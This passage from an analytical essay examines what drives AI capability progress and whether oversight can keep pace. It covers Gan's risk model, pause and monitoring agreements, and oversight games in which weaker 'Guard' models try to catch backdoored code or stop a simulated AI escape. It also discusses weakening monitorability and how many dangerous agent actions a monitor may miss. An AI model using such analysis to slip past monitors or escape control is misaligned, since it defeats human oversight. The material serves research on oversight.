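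Even the number of people in this calculation is uncertain. Anthropic counts anyone who wrote code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. If salespeople start writing small programs with AI, average output per contributor can fall even though researchers work as fast as before.

Cotra works backward from METR's finding of doubled progress to the labor speedup that would explain it. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 12-fold. Doubling that pace means growth of about 150-fold a year. If training compute still grows 3.5-fold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow about 43-fold. That is 3.5 cubed, or three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate in one year. Cotra allows for algorithmic progress two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experimental compute matter equally, labor has to speed up by the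 square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold.

The 2.5-fold and tenfold figures differ partly because Kwa's estimate covers only coding in the spring of 2026. They also come from different models. Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula to progress as a whole, so doubling it takes a 3.5-fold gain in labor. Cotra assumes that labor speeds up only algorithmic progress, which has to speed up enough to compensate for training compute that grows no faster than before.

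Cotra's calculation also conflicts with the view that labor and compute are strong complements. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labor could only double research input, not enough to make algorithms improve three times as fast. If METR is right about AI's role, either labor can replace compute more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI is also getting more out of each experiment, as it does in TasteVal.

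But we can't use the tenfold figure to test whether ideas are getting harder to find. Cotra derived it by assuming how labor turns into progress, so dividing progress by it would only return the assumption. We need an independent estimate of AI labor, and spending doesn't provide a good one. Bloom and colleagues could estimate labor by dividing research budgets by wages because people did the research. On TasteVal, the same method would count a run by Opus 5.5 as about a thirtieth of an expert's work, even though the model outperformed the expert.

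Progress per human hour is useful for planning how many people to hire and for comparing what companies achieve with their staff. It is much less useful for forecasting, because it can rise even when models improve no faster. If 10 people can supervise work that used to take 100, progress per human hour rises tenfold at the same rate of improvement. With full automation, there are no human hours left to divide by.

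Progress per effective hour is harder to measure, but it is the right quantity for predicting whether acceleration will continue. If it falls, the cause could be duplicated work, too few experiments or harder problems. A company can run more experiments if it buys more chips, but harder problems would slow progress even with plenty of compute. To tell these causes apart, companies would need to keep separate records of human hours, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute used for experiments.

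## Can past data show whether time, compute, money or labor drives progress?

As AI has improved, companies have also spent more money, used more compute and hired more researchers nearly every year. Plotting capability against any of these inputs, or against the date, gives a neat trend line. To find out which input drives progress, we would need to see the growth of one change while the others kept growing as before, and that has hardly happened yet.

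### Why every trend line fits

Suppose capability C rises in proportion to the logarithm of an input X, and X grows exponentially at rate g. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a straight line in time:

C = a + b × ln X, where X = X₀ × e^(g × t)

C = (a + b × ln X₀) + (b × g) × t

The two lines fit the data equally well because they are the same line with different labels on the horizontal axis. For example, by Epoch AI's figures, ECI scores have recently risen 14 points a year while training compute has grown 5-fold a year, which works out to 20 points per tenfold increase in compute. As long as compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the gain per year and the gain per tenfold increase give identical forecasts.

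Putting both variables into one regression can't separate their effects. If capability rises by p points a year on its own and by q points per unit of ln X, we can estimate only the total yearly rise, p + q × g, where g is the yearly increase in ln X. If X grows 5-fold a year, g is 1.61, and all three rows below fit the past data perfectly.

| Explanation | p | q | Points a year if compute growth halves |
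|---|---|---|---|
| Only time matters | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Both matter equally | 7 | 4.35 | 10.5 |
| Only compute matters | 0 | 8.7 | 7 |

Real inputs don't grow perfectly smoothly, so a regression could in principle use the irregularities to separate p from q, but they are hard to distinguish from errors in the capability scores and the compute estimates.

In this regression, p stands for whatever would have happened without growth in the measured input, such as discoveries made elsewhere. Money affects models only through what it buys, so a spending trend overlaps with the trends in compute and labor.

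Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, in proportion to e^(−m × t). Under Wright's law, from 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, x^(−w). If cumulative production grows as e^(g × t), each law implies the other, with w = m / g. The political scientist Devendra Sahal described this equivalence for manufacturing in 1979, as Scientific American recounts.

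### Evidence from other technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared such laws on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminum, transistors and solar panels. The data covered 10 to 39 years of production and inflation-adjusted unit cost for each technology. Moore's law predicts unit cost using only the date, Wright's law using only cumulative production, and Goddard's law using only the current year's production. The paper also tested a lagged version of Wright's law and two laws with more than one variable.

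Nagy and colleagues scored each law by fitting it to the data up to a past year and forecasting the cost in a later year. The error was the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of years, which gave 37,745 errors.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The fitted error rates imply that a typical ten-year forecast missed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7 under any of the five laws in the final ranking. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of law. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w clustered tightly around m / g, as Sahal's argument predicts.

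Nagy and colleagues dropped the sixth law, which combined time and cumulative production, because its forecast errors were large and inconsistent even though it fitted the past well. This is expected from the regression above, because many combinations of p and q fit the past and a little noise determines which one the regression gives.

A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. More data of this kind would therefore do little to show which law, if either, describes the true cause.

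Data from a period when production stopped growing exponentially would help. American military production in the Second World War first rose and then fell, so the date, annual production and cumulative production were only weakly correlated. Demand also came from the war, whereas in peacetime falling costs can raise production, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. AI has the same difficulty, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute.

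Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used this episode to separate the effects of experience and time. According to INET Oxford's summary, growing experience and a time trend independent of it contributed about equally to the fall in costs. So neither of the simple laws fully explains that fall.

That equal split may not apply to AI. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 technological domains, concludes that experience curves are more relevant to a single design made in one factory, while Moore's law better describes progress across changing designs. AI is closer to the second case, since each new model is a new design. But the paper also extends Sahal's relation to any measure of effort, so a steady trend over time could still reflect a steady increase in research.

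### A model in which compute drives everything

Scaling laws already establish that training compute is one cause of AI progress, but they don't show where better methods come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which better methods also come from compute.

The model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

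Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation is the idea production function, and its only research input is experimental compute, E.

Because β is positive, A can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms approach this rate within months when compute is growing quickly.

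They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research and development compute, R. This gives their main result:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the method stays the same. The horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model ε must also have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

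These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving 4-fold annual growth gives 2-fold growth, not 2.5-fold. Halving the growth rate of a horizon that had doubled every seven months would make it double every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by multiplying future compute growth by the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth. This is the same calculation as Sahal's m / g. Past data give such a ratio whether or not compute caused the horizon growth, so the prediction of a slowdown depends on the assumption that only experimental compute improves algorithms.

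#### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The model's assumption that ε is constant can be checked directly. If it holds, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models that share a method, and the slope should be the same in every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

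A single shared slope explained most of the variation within the groups, with an R² of 0.906. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, so the largest one had relatively little for its size. After adjusting for this, Whitfill and colleagues got an R² of 0.949 and an ε of about 0.45.

The fit is good, but most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The Llama models did attempt METR's own tasks, but under less careful conditions than usual. Even after the adjustment, returns showed some sign of diminishing at the top, and a curve that allowed for this fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

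The bigger limitation is that the test covers less than half of the growth the model has to explain. OpenAI's compute and time horizon had both grown about 3.3-fold a year. With ε at 0.45, a 3.3-fold increase in compute would raise the horizon only about 1.7-fold if algorithms stayed the same. The rest of the growth comes from better algorithms, and comparing AI models that use the same algorithms can't show what produced those improvements.

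The same calculation estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. This estimate is the growth left after subtracting the effect of training compute, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from experiments, staff or ideas published elsewhere.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements could be true if better algorithms come from experiments, which require compute, or if they depend heavily on both researchers and experiments.

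#### The forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Under those projections, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, four years later than on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

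Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. In the version with a curved relationship between compute and the horizon, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

These forecasts start from measurements that are now out of date. In February 2026, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, as METR recently measured, they would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around mid-2027. Starting from 5 hours, the bottom of that model's confidence interval, they would reach it in late 2027. Both dates fall before the projected slowdown, so the slowdown would hardly delay the milestone.

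The assumed starting pace can matter as much as the effect of compute. If the recent growth rate halved, the horizon would double every 258 days (about eight and a half months), which is not much slower than the seven-month trend that Whitfill and colleagues used as their baseline.

#### Adding labor

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. They acknowledge this and say the model would apply only until such a loop began.

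An appendix adds human researchers by replacing E in the second equation with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is labor and α is about 0.67. OpenAI's staff had grown 1.6-fold a year. With labor included, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The change is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute. If total research labor, human and AI together, grew 5-fold a year and kept growing at that rate when compute slowed, the same formula would give a drop of only about 30%. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so a compute slowdown would probably slow the growth of AI labor too. The more AI labor depends on compute, the closer the drop would be to 50%.

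### Did compute predict the speed-up from 2024 to 2026?

The faster progress that began in April 2024 can be used to test whether compute drives progress. Before then, the ECI record rose 8 points a year while training compute grew 5-fold a year. If compute drove progress and its effect stayed the same, the later rise of 15 points a year would have required compute to grow about 20-fold a year.

Compute grew far less than 20-fold a year. Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to frontier training compute for the whole period since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year. It also estimates that OpenAI's data center capacity, measured in electrical power, grew 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's compute probably grew somewhat faster than that, because newer chips do more work per watt.

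Extending the calendar trend from April 2024 gave a forecast for June 2026 that was far too low. The table compares it with compute-based forecasts, which start from the same record of 127.6 and use the old rate of 11.4 points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Forecast | Record in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 145 |
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 143 |
| Compute grows 5-fold a year | 145 |
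| Compute grows 6-fold a year | 147 |
| Actual record | 162.5 |

The date and 5-fold compute growth give the same forecast by construction. The other two rows show that knowing in advance how fast compute would grow would have helped very little. Even the highest forecast was more than 15 points too low, which is about a year of progress at the new rate.

After the break, the date predicted progress better than published compute figures did. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, a year after its release. A forecast based on the largest known run would have predicted no gain from scale in that time, but the ECI record rose 12.5 points between August 2025 and June 2026. Larger runs may well exist, but outsiders couldn't have used them in a forecast.

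A narrower measure of compute might have done better, because total training compute can hide a rapid shift toward reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 20-fold a year while the total grows 5-fold, its share quadruples each year. It would reach 100% in a little over three years, and after that it could grow no faster than the total. If this shift caused a speed-up in progress, the speed-up should be temporary, though growth in ECI scores has not slowed yet.

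In early 2024, however, nobody outside the companies had the data to estimate how much reinforcement learning would improve capabilities. Its effect is still hard to isolate because, as Epoch AI points out, companies used more inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, all within a few months. The effects of these changes are almost as hard to separate as those of time, compute, money and labor.

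The later speed-up at Anthropic is a better test of labor, because AI was by then doing a substantial part of the research. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's jump might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR later saw the company's internal figures and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz notes that the figures included training compute by domain, so METR's confidence carries some weight.

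A constant compute trend would have implied no change in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress gives labor slightly more weight than compute, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times, or 1.4 when it included other developers. Greenblatt correctly expected a speed-up but probably underestimated its size. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

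This is modest evidence that labor has become a separate driver of progress. It comes from one company over one year, and METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would be consistent with Greenblatt's forecast or even with almost no acceleration. It also doesn't show that labor drove the 2024 break, which came before AI could do much research.

### Events that could separate the inputs

A slowdown in compute growth would be the most direct test. If the growth rate of compute halved, a pure time trend would still predict 14 ECI points a year, while a pure compute trend would predict 7. After one year the forecasts would differ by 7 points, about the width of the confidence interval that Epoch AI gives for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 158.4). Two years of slower growth would make the difference much clearer, unless AI labor surged at the same time.

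A slowdown that large does not appear imminent. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year until then, compared with 3-fold a year before.

Growth in training compute could slow sooner, even if companies keep buying chips at the same pace. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing made up the difference, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and extrapolating from compute would give about 11 ECI points a year instead of 14.

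A limit on the length of runs doesn't reduce the number of chips a company owns, so total research compute could keep growing at the old rate. That would help separate the effect of training compute from that of experiments. But a company could also use more chips in each run, and then growth in training compute might not slow at all.

US export controls could help separate the effect of compute from that of time. They restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies' compute may grow more slowly than American companies' over the same period. If compute were the main driver of progress, the gap in capability should widen as the gap in compute does. But Chinese developers can learn from American models, which may keep the capability gap small even if compute matters a great deal at the frontier. Comparing companies that are equally far behind the leaders but have different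 access to chips would be more informative.

Changes in chip prices can help separate the effect of money from the effect of compute. If chips became much cheaper while spending stayed on trend, a compute-based forecast would predict faster progress and a spending-based one would not. If chips became more expensive instead, the compute-based forecast would predict slower progress.

A cap on research compute would be closer to an experiment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a proposal with a company that cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. This 3.3-fold cut equals about one year of compute growth at the rate in the Whitfill model. The model predicts that the company would eventually be about a year behind its old path and then advance at the old rate. If progress depended only on the date or on human labor, the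 cut would cause no delay.

The result would still need careful interpretation, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. A 3.3-fold cut in compute might therefore reduce useful results by much less than 3.3-fold. The cut could also reduce the number of AI systems a company runs as researchers, which would make it hard to separate the effect of less labor from the effect of fewer experiments.

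Better records could separate those two effects. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the GPU-hours of every workload, with separate categories for research and internal inference, and they think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of how it allocates compute and how much of its research is done by AI, and it plans to have outside evaluators verify the figures. Several companies would need to publish these figures over a period when their inputs grew at different rates. If only one company did, or if all the inputs kept growing together, the figures would be more precise but still wouldn't separate the two effects.

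## Which measure best predicts whether oversight can keep pace?

Oversight of AI means finding out what AI systems can do, watching what they do, and stopping them when necessary. Like AI research, these tasks take time, compute and human labor, but each needs them in very different proportions.

Laws, audits and tests are limited mostly by calendar time, and extra money speeds them up only a little. Legislators negotiate, regulators write detailed rules, and companies get a period in which to comply. Auditors have to agree on access, interview staff and check data. Test builders design tasks that models can't yet do and pay skilled people to attempt them, and timing those people on a week-long task takes at least a week.

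Safety research and automated monitoring depend more on compute, partly because the monitor is often another AI model that checks an agent's actions. Human review takes hours of attention. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Each part can improve and still fall behind. Suppose auditors cut the length of an audit from six months to four, while models start improving twice as fast. The audit is quicker, but models now gain a third more capability during it than they used to. To see whether oversight is keeping pace, we need both rates in one unit, and the simplest conversion turns delays into capability:

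capability gained during a delay = pace of progress × length of the delay

### How far models move while overseers work

Suppose a legislature passes an AI law that takes effect 18 months later. The record ECI score has risen about 15 points a year since Epoch AI's 2024 trend break. At that rate, the best model would score about 22 points higher when the law takes effect than when it passed, which is most of the gap between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, a one-hour horizon at passage would grow to about 23 hours by the time the law applied.

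If progress doubles, as METR's assessment suggests it has at Anthropic, AI will advance 45 points between the law's passage and the date it takes effect. Under METR's lower estimate for all developers together, it would advance between 31 and 32 points.

Lawmakers also have to guess the pace in advance. The drafters of a law passed in April 2024 and taking effect 18 months later would have expected the record to rise 12 points in that time, based on the trend up to then. It rose 22 points in the first 16 months.

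Audits take less time, but models can still improve before the results come out. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the company's models as of July 15 and was published 16 weeks later, on November 5. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. But METR also found a trend of 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and at that rate the company's best models would have gained about 9 points in those 16 weeks. Even if the review was right about the July models, it could leave readers unsure whether the risks were still low in November.

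Faster progress can make a test obsolete before it is finished. Suppose a new set of tasks takes a year to build and can measure models up to 20 ECI points beyond today's best. At 15 points a year, models outgrow the set after 16 months, so it is useful for four months. At 30 points a year, they outgrow it after eight months, four months before it is finished. METR's recent experience is consistent with this. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

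### Gan's model of safety knowledge

Converting a delay into ECI points shows how much models change, but not whether the change is dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that connects capability, safety research and risk. Its inputs describe an illustrative scenario, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability grows with research compute:

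dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

K is a developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) represents AI's contribution to AI research and rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1.

Safety knowledge, S, grows with months of work. While a developer gives 5% of its compute to safety, S rises by 0.086 a month, however capable the models are. Gan then combines the two to get the risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control:

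risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, and it accumulates with each month they exist. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each step in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both, and one more unit of S multiplies the risk at every later level by e^(−1), or about 0.37.

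At full speed, the whole range takes 18 months, but the two halves are very unequal.

| Capability range | Time | Safety knowledge added | Effect on later risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 15 months | 15 × 0.086 = 1.29 | Falls to 28% of its previous level |
| Second half | 3 months | 3 × 0.086 = 0.26 | Falls to 77% of its previous level |

Both halves cover the same amount of capability, but safety researchers learn five times as much during the first. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total risk falls in the second half. If the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 75%, then it is about 29% in the first 15 months and, if no catastrophe has happened by then, about 65% in the last three months.

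The imbalance comes mainly from the assumption that AI speeds up capability research but not safety research. By the end of the period, capability research is about 28 times as fast as at the start, because AI help multiplies its pace by 10 and extra compute multiplies it by another 2.8. Safety research gets neither boost, so safety knowledge per step of capability falls 28-fold. If AI also made safety research ten times as productive, the fall would be only 2.8-fold.

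OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher. This is plausible for work with a clear measure of success, such as improving a monitor's detection rate on known attacks, but less so for deciding whether a test would catch a kind of misbehavior nobody has seen. People may have to do that part, and in Gan's scenario they would have only three months to do it.

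#### More compute for safety, or more months?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to compare two policies for three competing developers. If every developer raises the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If they all instead follow a common rule that slows capability research so that the period lasts 69 months, the probability falls to 4.1%.

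The difference follows from how Gan turns compute into learning:

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × (safety share ÷ 5%)^0.5

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the share of compute makes learning only 1.6 times as fast. Over 18 months, the larger share produces 2.5 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, while 69 months at the original share produce 5.9.

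These results can't settle whether time or compute matters more for safety, because the answer is built into the formula. If learning rose in proportion to the safety share, a 25% share would produce 7.7 units in 18 months, more than the slow path does. Nobody has measured the relationship between learning and the safety share well enough to choose between the two versions. Gan set the 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe to 40%, a target from the AI Futures Project's example.

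Two other results depend less on the exact numbers. Cutting the share of compute used for capability research slows progress less than proportionally. Halving it from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22, because compute keeps growing and a slower developer has more of it at each later stage. The four extra months add about 0.35 units of safety knowledge.

Delay also helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Without safety research, S never rises, and each additional month adds exposure to the models already in use. Gan calls the reduction in total risk from one more month of delay the "value of a month", and it can be negative. So we can infer little about safety from the number of months unless we also know how much work overseers do in them.

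#### Why a pause leaves less time as compute grows

A pause is meant to stop capability from advancing while safety research continues, but it may not solve the problem of pace. If two countries agree to pause, each has to detect and respond to any secret advance by the other, and the time available to do so shrinks.

In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the other when the pause begins. If the follower secretly resumed research then, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress, 81% at the start, comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to absorb as the gap closes.

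Both countries keep buying chips during the pause. After 24 months, compute has grown 16-fold, so research runs four times as fast at the same level of capability. If the follower relied only on its own research, a job that took 12 months at the start would take just under four. Gan's full model also includes the spread of ideas, which doesn't get faster with compute, so the time falls less, from 12 months to 5.74.

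The capability gap between the countries is the same on both dates, so a monitor who tracked only the gap would miss that the time to respond had roughly halved.

Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. In the example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive once the catch-up time drops below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates are illustrative, like the inputs, but the mechanism requires only that compute keeps growing and speeds up research. That is one reason some proposals would cap compute as well as capability.

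### Can a weaker model oversee a stronger one?

In much oversight, one AI model checks another. Developers often want the checker to be an older or smaller model, because they have had more time to establish that they can trust it. If the checker is six months older than the model it checks, it is 7.5 ECI points behind at the recent pace of progress and 15 points behind if that pace doubles.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what such a gap does to the chance of success. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as chess federations do for players. The Guard's chance of winning is

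p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where G and H are the two ratings in that game. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general capability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Below some level of capability, a model is too weak to play a game. Above that level, its rating rises in a roughly straight line as capability increases, then levels off. The slope varied greatly between games and between roles.

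They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. The last column of the table gives their estimated success rates for this method when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general capability | Nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
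|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulation | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

The same gap gives a success rate of about one in two in Debate and one in ten in Backdoor Code. A constant gap in general capability can also become more dangerous as both models improve. Suppose that in some game the Guard's rating rises 0.2 points for each point of general capability and the Houdini's rises 0.8. If they start with equal ratings in the game and both gain 400 points of general capability, the Houdini moves 240 points ahead, and the Guard's chance of winning drops from 50% to 20%. If the two rates were swapped,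 it would rise to 80%.

Nesting makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If the Guard and Houdini ratings both rise one for one with general capability and neither role has an advantage, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, and two smaller steps both succeed 58% of the time. Developers therefore gain more from designing checks that favor the overseer than from adding layers of overseers.

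The games are much simpler than real oversight. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and the Guard, and people would often find them obvious. Stronger models were better at producing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them. Pretending to escape in a story is also very different from escaping. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and we have no good way to convert Arena ratings into ECI points, so we can't use the percentages to forecast how well a monitor would do in 2026. But it would be surprising if the central result, that success depends on the task as well as on the gap, disappeared in more complicated settings.

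More recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which has tracked the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. A monitor can therefore become less effective even if it improves as fast as the agent does.

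### What Anthropic measured in September 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to guess most of the quantities in these arguments. In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. The table gives the values and the main outside checks they still need, as listed in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026).

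| Measure | Value | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led research (August) | AI led 26% of the work, collaborated on or led over 90%, and did none fully autonomously | A shared method and a check on the AI that graded the work |
| Oversight of agents (August) | Monitors covered 100% of measured actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week | Detection rates for known misbehavior and independent attempts to evade the monitors |
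| Compute allocation (July 13–20) | 6% of AI research compute went to safety, or 12% within AI-led research | Published definitions and a repeat classification of a random sample |

The share of AI-led research was below 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Research counts as AI-led when a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude investigate how people and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then graded the level of automation. If that grader overstated automation by the same amount throughout, the reported share could be wrong, but the rise since February would still be real.

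The index measures who does the work, not how fast models improve. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI published its own measures of AI-assisted research and cautioned that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures because research has many bottlenecks. OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Those decisions take far fewer hours than the research, but the people making them rely on others, or on AI, for accurate reports of what the agents have done.

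The oversight figures need the most care because they don't show how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and IT之家 reports that the live monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions. If every block was justified, about 2,300 dangerous actions got through if the monitor caught 90% of them, and about 21,000 did if it caught half. The block rate and the 100% coverage would be the same in both cases.

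A second system examines what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the roughly 50 with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged. The quality of human review is therefore limited by the automated ranking that selects the cases.

The compute figure covers a single week, and Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A 6% share therefore doesn't mean that safety receives 6% of the company's effort.

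### Choosing a measure

Elapsed time is the easiest of these measures to observe and best fits the slowest parts of oversight. More compute does little to help a regulator that needs 18 months. But the number of months is informative only alongside the pace of progress. AI advances 15 points during a one-year testing period at the recent pace, and would advance 30 if the pace doubled. Elapsed time also works poorly for continuous monitoring, which involves no months-long wait.

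Outsiders could check the share of compute spent on safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But the share has weaknesses as a predictor. If total research compute grows fivefold in a year and the safety share falls from 6% to 3%, safety researchers still have 2.5 times as much compute as before. And a rising share doesn't help if the constraint is a shortage of good researchers or of ideas worth testing.

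Safety's share of compute can also miss changes that matter. IFP proposes that when automated research becomes too risky, companies should move compute and talent either to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Suppose a company gives 60% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and the rest to customers, then moves 20 percentage points from capability research to customers. Its safety share is still 5%, but it now uses one unit of compute on safety for every eight on capability research, compared with one for every twelve before. The ratio of safety compute to capability compute is a better measure because it captures this change, though it still measures effort rather than results.

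Review hours per AI action measure how much time people spend checking each action, which compute shares leave out. The measure is sound for actions that a person must approve one by one, such as giving an agent access to a critical system. If the number of such actions grows tenfold while review hours stay the same, each action gets a tenth of the attention. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, describes how reviewers simply approve after twenty requests. Their hours still appear in the records, although the review has stopped working. Neely also cites Anthropic's figure that the share of agent sessions spent on managing other agents, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months, so AI is already taking over some of this work.

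For finding out whether agents misbehave at all, hours per action is the wrong measure. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a certain kind of misbehavior, reading about 3,000 random transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.95

The random sample needed to find the pattern is practically the same size whether the company produces a million transcripts or a billion, so review per action can fall a thousandfold without making the pattern harder to find. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewing a sample of that size would take more than a year. Anthropic's reviewers see the most suspicious cases, so they should find problems much sooner, unless the automated ranking doesn't recognize them as suspicious.

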